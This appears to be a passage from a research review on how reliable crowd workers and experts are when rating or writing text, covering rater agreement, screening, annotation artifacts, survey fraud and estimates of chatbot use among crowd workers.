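The teachers didn't agree with one another much either. On human stories, the day 1 crowd's alpha equaled or exceeded theirs on all four scales. This is partly because alpha runs low when most scores are alike, and the teachers' grammar scores were mostly high. All three teachers gave a human story the same grammar score 35.5 percent of the time, compared with 15.5 percent for the crowd. The teachers agreed well only on the relevance of GPT-2's stories, where quality varied a great deal and alpha reached 0.54. They agreed no better than chance on likability.

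Two of the teachers later met to discuss the 60 stories on which they had disagreed most. They first rescored each story without seeing their old scores. In about a fifth of cases, one of them disagreed with their own earlier score, which they put down to a lapse. After discussion, they agreed on 80 percent of the stories. One dispute was over slang, which one teacher marked down as bad grammar and the other accepted because it suited the prompt. Both had read the story carefully, which could not be inferred from their low agreement alone.

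Experts and crowd workers alike often disagree when they judge open-ended text. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) gathers agreement figures from many earlier studies. Seven experts rating the quality of arguments reached an alpha of 0.22 at most, and crowd workers rating how funny 10,000 texts were reached 0.12. Readers judging the suspense of individual sentences agreed much more, at 0.52 to 0.57. What raters are asked to judge seems to matter at least as much as who they are, so a low alpha is poor evidence that crowd workers in particular are unreliable.

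The first test also used only three teachers. Karpinska and colleagues repeated it with three more, hired through Upwork, who rated human stories 4.55 for coherence and GPT-2's 3.99. That is reassuring, but six teachers are too few to show how teachers in general would rate the stories.

The workers in the experiment rated stories but didn't write any. Researchers sometimes cite it as evidence about crowd-written text too, but someone who skims a story when paid 20 cents to rate it might write a decent one for a few dollars.

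### What the ratings cost

Karpinska and colleagues paid workers 20 cents to rate a story on all four scales. Having three workers rate each of 200 stories cost $144, including Amazon's 20 percent fee. The first three teachers earned $125 each ($375 in total), and the three Upwork teachers earned $175 each ($525 in total). Those totals covered 400 stories, which is equivalent to $187.50 and $262.50 for 200.

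If a worker's four scores for a story count as one rating, the crowd cost 24 cents a rating, the first group of teachers 31 cents and the Upwork teachers 44 cents. But a requester who discards 42 percent of the crowd's ratings as rushed pays $144 for 348 usable ones. That is 41 cents each, more than the first group of teachers cost and almost as much as the Upwork teachers.

Crowd workers earned 35 cents for rating a pair of stories side by side, so three ratings of all 400 stories cost $210, or $252 with the same fee. That is less than the $288 that two separate crowd runs would cost, and much less than the $375 or $525 for teachers. Side-by-side rating by crowd workers, with no ratings discarded, was therefore the cheapest design that clearly separated GPT-2 from human writers. It suits only studies that have a human story to pair with each model-written one, and it still understated the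 gap that the teachers saw.

### Whether training helps

If part of the problem is that workers don't know what to look for, a short lesson might help. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August et al., 2021) tested this with 780 workers on Mechanical Turk, who each read five short passages and judged whether a person or a program had written each one. Because the task has right answers, the team could measure accuracy as well as agreement. The passages were stories, local news articles and recipes, and each worker saw human passages mixed with passages from either GPT-2 or its successor, GPT-3.

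In a study by Clark and colleagues, untrained workers judging whether a person or a machine had written a passage were right 57.9 percent of the time with GPT-2 and 49.9 percent with GPT-3, where guessing would score 50 percent. They were no less confident with GPT-3, and judged about two-thirds of the passages in the GPT-3 groups to be human writing. In a sample of the reasons workers gave, 47 percent concerned form, such as spelling, grammar and style, which GPT-3 already handled well, and 25 percent concerned content. Workers also drew opposite conclusions from the same feature, with some taking a spelling mistake as a sign of a human writer and others as a sign of a machine.

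Another 1,170 workers had one of three short lessons before judging GPT-3's passages:

| Lesson | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Written advice on what to look for | 52% |
| Three practice passages, with the answers explained | 55% |
| Three pairs of human and machine passages, with the answers explained | 53% |

Only the practice passages improved results significantly overall, and the improvement was not significant for stories, news or recipes taken separately. The passages also changed how people read, doubling the share of reasons that concerned content to 50 percent. But alpha never rose above 0.11 with any lesson, and the groups that agreed more were not more accurate. The team also tried having workers rewrite the machine's text to make it more human, but fewer than 30 percent stayed with the task, and the team dropped it.

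A worker who cannot tell machine-written text from human writing may still judge quality well. A short GPT-3 recipe may have been as good as a human one, and rating the two alike would then be correct. But the experiment does show that workers mostly judged the text's surface features, and that a few minutes of training shifted their attention without making them much more accurate.

Long practice seems to teach people to recognize machine-written text in a way that a short lesson cannot. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, had nine people sort magazine and newspaper articles from imitations by GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI. Four of the nine rarely or never used language models for writing. They caught 56.7 percent of the machine-written articles and mislabeled about half of the human ones, yet rated their confidence at 4 out of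 5. The other five often wrote with language models and received no training from the researchers. They caught 92.7 percent of the machine-written articles and mislabeled about 4 percent of the human ones.

Those five then judged 300 articles, including some by other models and some that the team had altered to avoid detection. Their majority vote was wrong on one article. Voting mattered because one of the five caught only 16.7 percent of the articles by a newer model, o1-Pro, and none of the altered ones.

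All nine readers were freelancers from Upwork, paid $2 an article, so even the best judges in this study came from an online marketplace. The best judges shared no credential, but they all regularly worked with chatbots. Russell and colleagues found one of them in their first group and then recruited four more with similar backgrounds, so their result shows that such readers exist but not how common they are in an ordinary crowd.

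### Screening for workers who agree

A requester can also test many workers and keep the best. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023) started with 200 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States who had approval rates of at least 99 percent and more than 1,000 approved tasks. After some instruction, each worker judged three summaries of news articles and other documents on six yes-or-no questions, such as whether everything in the summary appeared in the source. The last document also contained an attention check.

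Despite their excellent records, 62 of the 200 workers missed that line. Only 26 noticed it and made no more than one mistake on the questions. They qualified for a longer test, which involved scoring 40 summaries from 1 to 10 on how well each captured the important information. Twelve finished it. The whole search cost $514, or about $43 for each worker kept. Most of the 200 earned only $1 for a test whose pay Zhang and colleagues estimated at $2 an hour, so avoiding wasted ratings saved money partly at the expense of rejected workers.

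The workers who passed the screening were far more consistent than an ordinary crowd. When eight of them later compared summaries with a reference text, their alpha was 0.534, compared with 0.080 for 276 workers who had passed only the basic filters. Removing the fastest workers from the larger group hardly changed its alpha. In the longer test, the best-matched pair of screened workers had a kappa of 0.55, while three researchers who specialise in generated text reached at most 0.268.

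The screened workers' scores had a correlation of 0.03 with experts' scores on a sample of 50 questions. This estimate is too imprecise to show that the workers were wrong, since the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.61 to 0.65. But the correlation was lower than expected, and the paper warns that its screening selects for agreement and does not guarantee correct ratings.

### When workers agree and experts do not

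In a much larger set of ratings, agreement among raters was a poor guide to accuracy. SummEval, a public dataset from 2021, contains 1,600 summaries of 100 news articles, written by 16 programs. Five crowd workers and three experts scored every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The two groups' scores had almost no correlation, and SummEval relied on the experts' scores.

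Narayanan (2026) reanalyzed these ratings in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, measuring each group separately. A single crowd worker's scores correlate at 0.61 to 0.63 with the average of the other four, but the crowd's average correlates at only 0.006 to 0.072 with the experts' average. By the usual test of reliability, the five workers' average coherence score is slightly more reliable than the three experts' (0.83 against 0.79), partly because it pools more people. A requester who checked only whether the workers agreed with each other would therefore have missed their disagreement with the experts.

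The crowd's ratings don't show which program writes the best summaries, which is the main purpose of collecting such data. The choice of program explains about 1 percent of the variation in the crowd's scores, no more than chance would produce, compared with 18 to 34 percent for the experts. The article being summarized explains more of the variation in the crowd's scores, 11 to 16 percent. Workers may have been rating how much they liked the news story, though Narayanan does not identify a cause. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) reports a similar failure on the same four criteria. The crowd's ratings barely distinguished one criterion from another, and on consistency their agreement with the experts (alpha) was −0.35.

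There are reasons to be cautious about this comparison. The experts rated in two rounds and saw one another's scores before the second, while the workers never saw other ratings. Narayanan also stresses that a difference between the groups doesn't prove the experts right. The complete lack of correlation is itself suspicious, since even a hurried reader should notice the worst summaries. A clerical error could produce the same pattern. If someone had attached the crowd's scores to the wrong summaries of the right articles, the workers would still agree with one another, but their scores would no longer correlate with those of the programs or the experts. There is no direct evidence of such an error, but Narayanan's checks of the data, which reproduce the published agreement figures, would not reveal one.

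Narayanan points to a 2021 machine translation study that also supports the finding. In that study, professional translators and crowd workers ranked the competing systems in substantially different orders.

### Lay and expert readers of newer models

GPT-2's stories were often incoherent, so a worker who rated them as highly as human ones had made a mistake. Newer models write fluent prose, and a reader who prefers it may have different taste from an expert. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, ran the largest comparison. They hired 28 writers, nearly all from leading American postgraduate writing programmes, to compose passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 famous authors. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated readers from Prolific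 then compared pairs of passages, one human and one AI, and chose the better-written one. Nobody knew which passage was AI-written, and no writer judged their own work.

The two groups disagreed. The published result is an odds ratio, which divides the odds that a reader picks the AI passage by the odds that the reader picks the human one. If $p$ is the share of choices that go to the AI, then

$$\text{odds ratio} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

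The writers chose the AI passage about 27 percent of the time (odds ratio 0.13), while the Prolific readers chose it about 57 percent of the time (odds ratio 1.82). The writers agreed with one another moderately (kappa 0.41), but the readers hardly agreed at all (kappa 0.08). The readers' slight preference for AI was still statistically clear because 19 of them judged each pair.

Chakrabarty and colleagues then trained separate copies of GPT-4o on the complete works of 30 of the authors. The writers now preferred the AI's text in 58 percent of their choices, and the Prolific readers in 70 percent. The gap shrank from about 30 percentage points to 12, and a requester who asked only which text was better would have got the same answer from both groups.

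Carelessness does not easily explain the readers' choices. Readers had to justify each choice in two or three sentences, and the researchers checked these explanations with detection software to exclude anyone who had used a chatbot. They also excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on a pair. Some skimmers probably remained, since two passages of 200 words or more take far longer than that to read. Random choices would have pulled the result towards 50 percent, so they do not explain why it moved away from 50 percent. But skimmers could still have favoured whichever passage was easier to take in.

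The reasons people gave suggest that writers and lay readers value different things in a text. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) compares the explanations of the same 28 writers with those of 131 lay judges from Prolific. The lay judges mostly praised passages for being clear, well organised and easy to follow. The writers discussed narrative voice, imagery, sentence structure and the inner lives of characters. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) tries to explain why ordinary readers in one earlier study of AI fiction preferred AI text to work by top writers, while literary experts in two others preferred professional writers to AI. It also identifies a group of mostly lay readers who care about readability and rich vocabulary.

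The experts' taste is not necessarily the correct one. The 28 judges had similar training and assessed one another's work, so they may have favoured a style that their programmes teach. They also earned $7.50 or more for each comparison, while the Prolific readers earned about $15 an hour. The public's ratings are the more valid measure of what the public will enjoy reading, and the low agreement among them is a reason to ask more people.

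That defence does not hold for tasks with a professional standard. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared crowd workers with trained experts on 21 components of empathy in supportive messages. The median agreement between the two groups was a weighted kappa of 0.33. The workers also gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 components, and adding more workers would not correct this shared bias.

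Agreement between workers can be low on Prolific as well as on Mechanical Turk. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests whether AI assistants leave people in control of their own decisions, 468 Prolific workers assessed 900 assistant responses. Even with attention checks, the average alpha between one worker and the mean of the others was 0.320. When the researchers inspected cases where the workers disagreed with a model used as a judge, the researchers tended to side with the model.

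Evidence about more recent models is thinner. The three models that Chakrabarty and colleagues tested date from 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. The same paper cites a New York Times quiz of March 2026 in which 54 percent of more than 86,000 readers preferred AI passages to human ones. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), readers preferred GPT-5's stories to GPT-4o's about 60 percent of the time. The study also compared two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Across all the pairs, one reader preferred the model that reasons before writing 80 percent of the time, and another only 36.7 percent. The study did not compare experts with lay readers, or AI stories with human ones. It is unclear whether trained writers would still prefer human prose to that of the best models of late 2026, and their switch to the AI after fine-tuning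 is a reason to doubt it.

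## Was crowd-written text reliable before chatbots?

Before ChatGPT, most answers that crowd workers wrote were acceptable individually, but as a set they were repetitive enough for software to exploit. On Mechanical Turk, a sizeable minority of workers made almost no effort. How many did so depended heavily on how requesters chose workers and what they checked.

### Shortcuts in a sentence-writing task

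The clearest evidence of repetition comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers built two large datasets for this task, SNLI (2015) and MultiNLI (2018), by giving crowd workers a sentence (the premise) and asking them to write three more. Workers wrote one sentence that must be true if the premise is (entailment), one that might be true (neutral), and one that must be false (contradiction).

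Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, showed that labels can often be predicted from the workers' sentences alone. These sentences should not be enough, because each label describes how a worker's sentence relates to its premise. But a simple classifier that looked at little more than single words and adjacent pairs, and never saw the premise, did far better than always guessing the most common label.

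| Test set | Most common label | Classifier without the premise |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% |
| MultiNLI, same genres as the training data | 35.4% | 53.9% |
| MultiNLI, other genres | 35.2% | 52.3% |

One SNLI premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks who is talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed sentence is "There are at least three people on a loading dock." The neutral one is "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family", and the contradiction is "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." A reader could guess all three labels without seeing the premise. "At least" replaces an exact number with a safe minimum, which is a quick way to write something true. The neutral sentence adds a motive that the premise neither confirms nor rules out, and the contradiction uses "not" to deny something.

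To find such clues across the whole dataset, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information of each word $w$ and label $c$:

$$\text{PMI}(w, c) = \log \frac{p(w, c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}$$

The fraction is the rate at which the word and the label occur together, divided by the rate expected if they were unrelated. If the three labels are equally common, a word spread evenly across them scores 0, and a word that appears only in contradictions scores $\log 3$, or about 1.1. Negative words such as "nobody" and "never" were associated with contradiction. So were "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity, and "cat", probably because so many of the premises were about dogs. The five strongest markers of contradiction in SNLI each appeared in at most 3.2 percent of contradictions, so the classifier must have combined many small clues.

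Some of these habits came from the task instructions. SNLI's instructions gave the example of two dogs running through a field, with "There are animals outdoors" as the entailed sentence. "Animal" and "outdoors" were among the five strongest markers of entailment in the resulting data. The example's neutral sentence added a purpose (the dogs were running to catch a stick), just as the sentence about the woman's family does. Worker advocates could fairly cite this as a case of workers following the examples requesters gave them.

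None of these sentences is wrong. Gururangan and colleagues stress that the problem lies in the mix of examples, so a requester who read ten of them would find nothing to reject. The problem shows up when researchers test a model. The best of three leading models at the time scored 86.5 percent on SNLI overall, 93.4 percent on the items the simple classifier had guessed correctly, and 72.7 percent on the rest. Part of that drop comes from how the items were split, since the remaining items are the ones whose clues mislead. But 72.7 percent is about twice the score expected from chance, so the model had learned more than the clues.

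Other datasets had the same problem. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites work by Poliak and colleagues in which models that never saw the premise did better than always guessing the most common label in six of ten datasets. In *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020), three newer models scored between 35 and 36 percent on MultiNLI, roughly chance, when the researchers removed the premises. That doesn't show that the clues were gone, because the models had trained with premises and lost them only at test time, which made the input unfamiliar.

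### Models that recognise the writer

A dataset can also reflect the habits of a few prolific workers. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied MultiNLI and two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. Dozens or hundreds of workers contributed to each dataset, but the five busiest wrote about 22 percent of MultiNLI, 53 percent of OpenBookQA and 70 percent of CommonsenseQA.

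Geva and colleagues first tested whether BERT, a 2018 language model from Google, could identify who wrote an example. For the five busiest CommonsenseQA writers, its F1 score (a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, with 1 as perfect) ranged from 0.76 to 0.91. On MultiNLI, every score was below 0.5. Giving the model each writer's identity raised its accuracy on OpenBookQA from 52.2 to 56.4 percent, even though the right answer should not depend on who wrote the question.

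They then tested the model on workers whose writing it had never seen. In all five OpenBookQA trials, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than with a random split of the same size, though the individual figures are rough because each trial used only about 45 to 130 questions. On the other two datasets, accuracy was lower in only about half the trials.

To rule out the possibility that the unfamiliar workers had simply written harder questions, Geva and colleagues held back everything by one prolific worker at a time, then moved 10 to 30 percent of it into the training data. Accuracy on the rest rose by 10 to 20 points for each of the top five writers in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, which would not have happened if the questions were merely hard. The same step made little difference on MultiNLI, which had many more examples and spread them over more writers.

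Hiring a small group of carefully screened workers makes ratings more consistent, but in a writing task it makes the text less varied. Geva and colleagues recommend having different people write the training data and the test questions.

### Careless and dishonest survey answers

The workers behind these datasets were at least doing the task. Evidence about workers who don't do the task comes mostly from surveys, where respondents click through questions and write a line or two. In the summer of 2018, several researchers noticed a burst of nonsense in their Mechanical Turk data. The main cause was people abroad who routed their connections through rented servers to take surveys meant for Americans, though many had suspected bots.

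An audit of 37 earlier surveys, with 24,610 respondents, showed that the practice was not new. About 20 percent of respondents in the summer and autumn of 2018 had connected from abroad or through such a server. The share had already passed 15 percent in April 2015. All 37 surveys were meant only for US workers with an approval rate of at least 95 percent.

The same researchers ran two more surveys in August and September 2018, with 576 and 1,440 respondents. They flagged anyone who failed one of five checks, such as describing the survey's task in a few words, for which some people wrote only "NICE". In August, 2.8 percent of ordinary US respondents failed, compared with 23.9 percent of those behind a rented server. In September, the rates were 8.6 and 48.2 percent. The August survey also had four questions about politics, and respondents were not supposed to look up the answers. Ordinary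 respondents spent an average of 30 seconds on them and got 2.7 right, while those behind a server spent 135 seconds and got 2.3 right. The extra time suggests, though only indirectly, that some workers were already looking up answers.

*An MTurk Crisis?* (Chmielewski and Kucker, 2020) compared four waves of data from before, during and after that summer. More participants failed the validity checks during the summer and, to some extent, afterwards. A standard personality questionnaire became less reliable, and well-established findings failed to replicate. Excluding participants who failed the checks reduced these problems. Ahler, Roush and Sood ran three surveys between 2018 and 2020 and judged 25 to 35 percent of their data to be of doubtful quality, but they too found no "bot epidemic".

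*Data quality in online human-subjects research* (Douglas, Ewell and Brauer, 2023) is the most useful comparison of platforms. The researchers gave the same survey to US respondents from five sources. They counted a respondent as good if the person failed at most one of five attention checks, took at least three minutes, and met several other conditions. The survey also had a comment box that respondents could leave blank without penalty.

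| Source | Respondents | Good respondents | Sensible or blank comment | Cost per good respondent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk | 500 | 26.4% | 82.2% | $4.36 |
| CloudResearch | 505 | 62.0% | 99.0% | $2.00 |
| Prolific | 496 | 67.9% | 99.2% | $1.90 |
| Qualtrics | 575 | 53.2% | 99.3% | $8.17 |
| Psychology students | 555 | 52.8% | 99.6% | Course credit |

The paper appeared in March 2023, and recruiting the students alone took 14 weeks, so ChatGPT probably played little or no part. The 26.4 percent figure reflects a strict standard, because a good respondent also needed a location that nobody else in the sample shared. Only 53.4 percent of the Mechanical Turk group had a unique location, and software that estimates location from an internet address can place two honest people at the same spot. The optional comment box is better evidence about written work, and nearly 18 percent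 of the Mechanical Turk group wrote something meaningless in it.

CloudResearch's respondents were also Mechanical Turk workers, from a vetted group that the company sells access to. *Evaluating CloudResearch’s Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality* reports that the company had assessed about 165,000 workers and blocked about 65,000 of them. Douglas and colleagues required the same approval rate and minimum experience for both groups, so the gap between 82 and 99 percent sensible comments probably comes from the extra vetting and is little evidence against crowd work in general.

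Researchers disagree about whether requesters could do such screening themselves. Kay (2025), in *Why you shouldn't trust data collected on MTurk*, gave people 27 pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". People who agree with one statement should tend to disagree with the other, and for most pairs they did in samples of 100 from Prolific and 100 from Connect, another platform. In two Mechanical Turk samples totalling 1,000 people, those who agreed with one statement tended to agree with its opposite for more than 96 percent of the pairs, as happens when many people tick roughly the same point on the scale for every statement. Neither common attention checks nor recruiting workers with high reputations solved the problem, which conflicts with Chmielewski and Kucker's more hopeful result. Mechanical Turk may have got worse between the two studies.

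Webb and Tangney concluded in 2022 that only 14 of the 529 participants in their Mechanical Turk study, or 2.6 percent, were humans giving valid answers. Cuskley and Sulik (2024), in *The burden for high quality online data collection lies with researchers*, object that readers took this as a rate for the whole platform, although Webb and Tangney had said it was not.

Survey failure rates are a poor guide to how workers perform on tasks where writing is the main job. Workers, and often researchers, treat the comment box at the end of a survey as an afterthought. Someone who types "NICE" there might write a proper paragraph if that were the main task.

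### Workers who correct one another

Bernstein, Little and colleagues (2010) built *Soylent*, an add-in for Microsoft Word that sent passages to Mechanical Turk workers for shortening or proofreading. After dozens of experiments, they estimated that roughly 30 percent of the results from open-ended tasks were poor. Some workers did as little as possible, such as one who corrected a single letter in a paragraph full of mistakes. Others did too much, such as one who replaced a single adjective with ten.

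Their remedy was to split the job so that nobody had control of the whole text. For shortening, it ran as follows:

1. Up to ten workers mark passages that could be shorter. The program keeps any passage that at least a fifth of them marked.
2. About five other workers each rewrite that passage and cannot touch anything else.
3. About five more vote on the rewrites. Nobody votes on their own.

Separating the first two steps stops a lazy worker from fixing only the easiest mistake. The voting worked well for proofreading. Across five error-filled texts, workers found 33 of 49 errors and fixed 29 of those 33, while Word's checker found 15. Workers fixed that many even though 45 percent of the individual corrections they proposed were ungrammatical, because voters only had to pick the best one. If mistakes were independent, three suggestions would all be bad 9 percent of the time, and five would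 all be bad 2 percent of the time.

For shortening, voters had to throw out every bad rewrite and keep the rest, which was harder. Of 126 rewrites, 37 were ungrammatical. Voters removed 19 of those along with 15 good ones, so the ungrammatical share fell only from 29 to 20 percent.

Soylent is good evidence that a crowd can produce decent text even when some of its members can't. It also caught a mistake in the *Soylent* paper that eight authors and six reviewers had missed. But the evaluation was small, and the workers were editing other people's prose for errors that a stranger could recognise. The method is no use for collecting opinions or personal stories, because the finished text is no longer one person's work.

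### Four ways to collect hard questions

*What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* (Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues, 2021) is the best test of how to improve original writing. The researchers randomly assigned Mechanical Turk workers to one of four procedures for writing multiple-choice questions about a passage, and collected about 1,500 questions from each group. All the workers had strong records, and the researchers estimated that every group earned at least $15 an hour.

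One group just wrote questions. Another also explained what made each question hard. The remaining two groups completed a tutorial and three practice rounds, with feedback after each, and only the best writers advanced. In one of these groups, experts graded all the practice work. In the other, experts graded the first round, and workers who had advanced graded the next two.

The questions were meant to be clear to people but difficult for models. The table shows how far two models fell below human accuracy on questions where every human checker agreed.

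| Procedure | Cost per question | Gap, RoBERTa | Gap, UnifiedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing only | $1.75 | 7.0 points | 2.9 points |
| Writing with explanations | $2.00 | 5.5 points | 2.9 points |
| Training, mostly graded by workers | $5.00 | 9.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Training, graded by experts | $3.76 | 13.9 points | 6.7 points |

Only expert-graded training clearly worked, roughly doubling the gap. It also left fewer clues of the kind that Gururangan and colleagues found. A model given the passage and answer options but not the question answered 52.0 percent of these questions correctly, compared with 69.9 percent of those from the writing-only group. Workers were poor substitutes for the experts as graders, with an alpha of 0.33 compared with 0.65, and paying them made their version the most expensive of the four.

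The training combined lessons, feedback and selection, so it is unclear which helped. Only a fifth of the workers who finished the tutorial reached the final round, and selection alone might explain much of the result. The harder questions were no better for training a model, though the datasets may have been too small to show a difference.

Asking workers for explanations failed. In a sample of 100 explanations, about 48 were duplicates or near-duplicates of others, and nearly all of those were empty remarks that would fit any question. The same group's questions were mostly sound, and human checkers rejected only about 6 percent of them, compared with about 4 percent from the writing-only group. The pay was fair, but as Nangia and colleagues point out, workers had no explicit incentive to explain well. They probably saw the explanation as a formality.

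### How much of the problem is older than ChatGPT

A fair baseline for model-written answers is therefore well short of careful, original prose. On Mechanical Turk, between a sixth and a half of the free text in these studies was poor, depending on the task. *Virtual conversational agents versus online forms*, published in October 2022, cites earlier reports of workers pasting in text from websites, and its research team discarded 67 of 391 responses for comments such as "NICE" and "WELL". In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, four researchers asked whether cheating by crowd workers was new at all. But the text was much better where the requester was clearly paying for the writing itself, and where someone had vetted the workers. On Prolific and CloudResearch, 99 percent of comments were sensible.

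Chatbots mainly made careless work harder for requesters to spot. An answer like "NICE", a repeated sentence or broken English reveals a careless worker, but a worker who makes just as little effort with a chatbot can submit a fluent paragraph. People who use the same chatbot also tend to submit similar text, whereas the older shortcuts varied from worker to worker. None of these studies followed the same workers on the same task before and after ChatGPT's release, so they cannot show how many model-written answers replaced careless work and how many replaced good work.

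## How many workers let a language model write their answers?

Crowd workers earn a fixed fee per task, so finishing faster raises their hourly pay. In June 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to summarise a medical abstract. They estimated that this would take about four minutes, which comes to $15 an hour. If a worker used a chatbot to finish in one minute, for example, they would earn $60 an hour.

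Actual time savings seem to be smaller. In a later experiment on Prolific, Veselovsky and colleagues found that workers who admitted using a model took 21.9 percent less time than those who denied it. That would raise pay from $15 an hour to about $19. The average includes workers for whom the researchers had made chatbots awkward to use, so other workers probably save more. Workers who edited a chatbot's draft may have saved less, and the team suspects they were also less likely to admit using one.

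The incentive explains why workers might use a chatbot, but neither it nor the reports of model use from 44 researchers in the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues shows how many do. To estimate the prevalence, meaning the share of answers or workers involved, researchers need a way to tell model-written answers from human ones and some idea of how often that method is wrong.

### Forty-six summaries on Mechanical Turk

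Veselovsky and colleagues first tried a commercial detector, GPTZero, but it recognised only six of ten summaries they had generated with ChatGPT, so they trained a classifier for this task. The examples of human writing were 16 medical abstracts and 128 good summaries of them, which crowd workers had written for the 2019 experiment on information loss. The examples of machine writing were 320 summaries that ChatGPT produced from the same instructions the workers would get. The classifier was right 99 percent of the time on summaries held back from training and 97 percent of the time on abstracts it had never seen.

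Forty-four workers then produced 46 usable summaries. The classifier estimated the probability that a language model had written each one, and the team had to choose the threshold above which a summary counted as model-written.

| Probability required | Summaries counted | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21 of 46 | 46% | 31–61% |
| 98% | 15 of 46 | 33% | 20–45% |

The paper's well-known estimate of 33 to 46 percent spans the results at these two cutoffs, which differ by six summaries. It is not a margin of error. The confidence intervals are wider because the sample has only 46 summaries, and even these intervals don't account for the classifier's mistakes.

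To check the classifier, the team used records of what workers typed, copied and pasted, which the classifier itself had not used. Workers had pasted something into 41 of the summaries and typed the other five entirely. At the stricter cutoff, the classifier flagged none of those five. Veselovsky and colleagues take this as a sign that it rarely flags human writing by mistake (a low false positive rate).

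Five summaries are too few to show that. If the false positive rate is $f$, five human-written summaries all escape with probability $(1-f)^5$. That probability stays above 5 percent until $f$ reaches

$$1 - 0.05^{1/5} \approx 0.45$$

so zero flags out of five still allows a false positive rate of up to about 45 percent (a one-sided 95 percent bound). It isn't very striking, either, that all 15 flags fell on pasted summaries. If someone scattered 15 flags at random over the 46, the five typed summaries would all escape about 12 percent of the time.

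The pasted text itself is more informative. Many workers had pasted sentences from the abstract, which doesn't require a chatbot. The team measured the longest passage that each summary shared with its abstract, as a fraction of the abstract's length. In 13 pasted summaries this was under 10 percent, and the classifier flagged ten of them, compared with five of the other 28. Much of the text in those ten probably came from somewhere other than the abstract, and a chatbot is the most likely source.

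This check also has a weakness, because the classifier's training data included the original abstracts as examples of human writing. The classifier would therefore tend to label a summary with many copied sentences as human, even if a language model wrote the rest. This may partly explain why summaries with little copying were flagged more often.

The classifier may also have missed some cases because it was trained on unedited ChatGPT text. A worker who rewrote a few sentences or used a different model would have been harder to catch.

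The choice of task limits the result more than any of these errors do. Veselovsky and colleagues chose summarising because it is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot, and a worker could paste the instructions into the chatbot as a prompt. They say that the figure may not hold for other tasks, and they labelled the paper a work in progress. Later papers often omit these cautions. Velutharambath and colleagues, for instance, cite the paper as an estimate that 30 to 40 percent of crowd workers rely on language models to produce text.

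### The same task on Prolific

On 3 July 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues repeated the task with 168 Prolific workers, who were paid £9 an hour and given no instructions about chatbots. (The 2025 journal version gives 161 workers but the same percentages. The larger number fits better, since 56 of 168 is 33.3 percent and no whole number out of 161 gives that figure.) They trained a new classifier on more human summaries and on text from both ChatGPT and GPT-4, then used its output to estimate language model use in three ways.

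| Method | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count summaries with a probability above 50% | 33.3% | 25.9–40.1% |
| Adjust the probabilities to match the classifier's accuracy, then average them | 35.2% | 29.8–40.6% |
| Count as in the first row, then correct for the classifier's error rates | 35.4% | 27.8–43.0% |

The averaging method counts doubtful cases in part, so a summary with a probability of 0.3 adds 0.3 to the total. The close agreement between the three rows does not rule out a shared error, because all three use the same classifier. If it mistakes a certain kind of human prose for a model's, every row will be too high.

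GPTZero, a more independent comparison, flagged 28.5 percent of the summaries. The two detectors agreed on 86 percent of the texts the team ran through both.

The copying records are also more useful for Prolific than for Mechanical Turk, because far more people worked without copying. About 53 percent of Prolific workers copied text, while 89 percent of Mechanical Turk workers pasted it. The classifier flagged 55 percent of summaries by Prolific workers who copied and 9 percent of the rest. It had no information about copying, so the large gap is good evidence that it was detecting something real.

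The 9 percent amounts to about seven of the 79 workers who did not copy anything. The false positive rate in actual use was around 9 percent if all seven wrote their own summaries, and lower if some of them retyped a chatbot's answer from another window or a phone.

### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

A detector's raw count mixes two groups, the model-written answers it catches and the human-written answers it flags by mistake. Let $t$ be the true share of model-written answers, $d$ the detection rate (the share of model-written answers that it catches) and $f$ the false positive rate. The flagged share $F$ is then

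$$F = t\,d + (1 - t)\,f$$

and solving for $t$ gives

$$t = \frac{F - f}{d - f}$$

or, in words, the flagged share minus the false positive rate, divided by the detection rate minus the false positive rate.

If the Prolific classifier caught 97 percent of model-written summaries and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human ones, the true share of model-written summaries would be $(33.3 - 9)/(97 - 9)$, or 27.6 percent. The table gives the share under other assumptions.

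| | 75% of model-written summaries caught | 97% caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of human summaries wrongly flagged | 43.6% | 33.6% |
| 9% wrongly flagged | 36.8% | 27.6% |

Across plausible pairs of error rates, the estimate ranges from a little over a quarter to a little over two-fifths, before allowing for sampling error. About a third is therefore a fair estimate for this task on Prolific in the summer of 2023.

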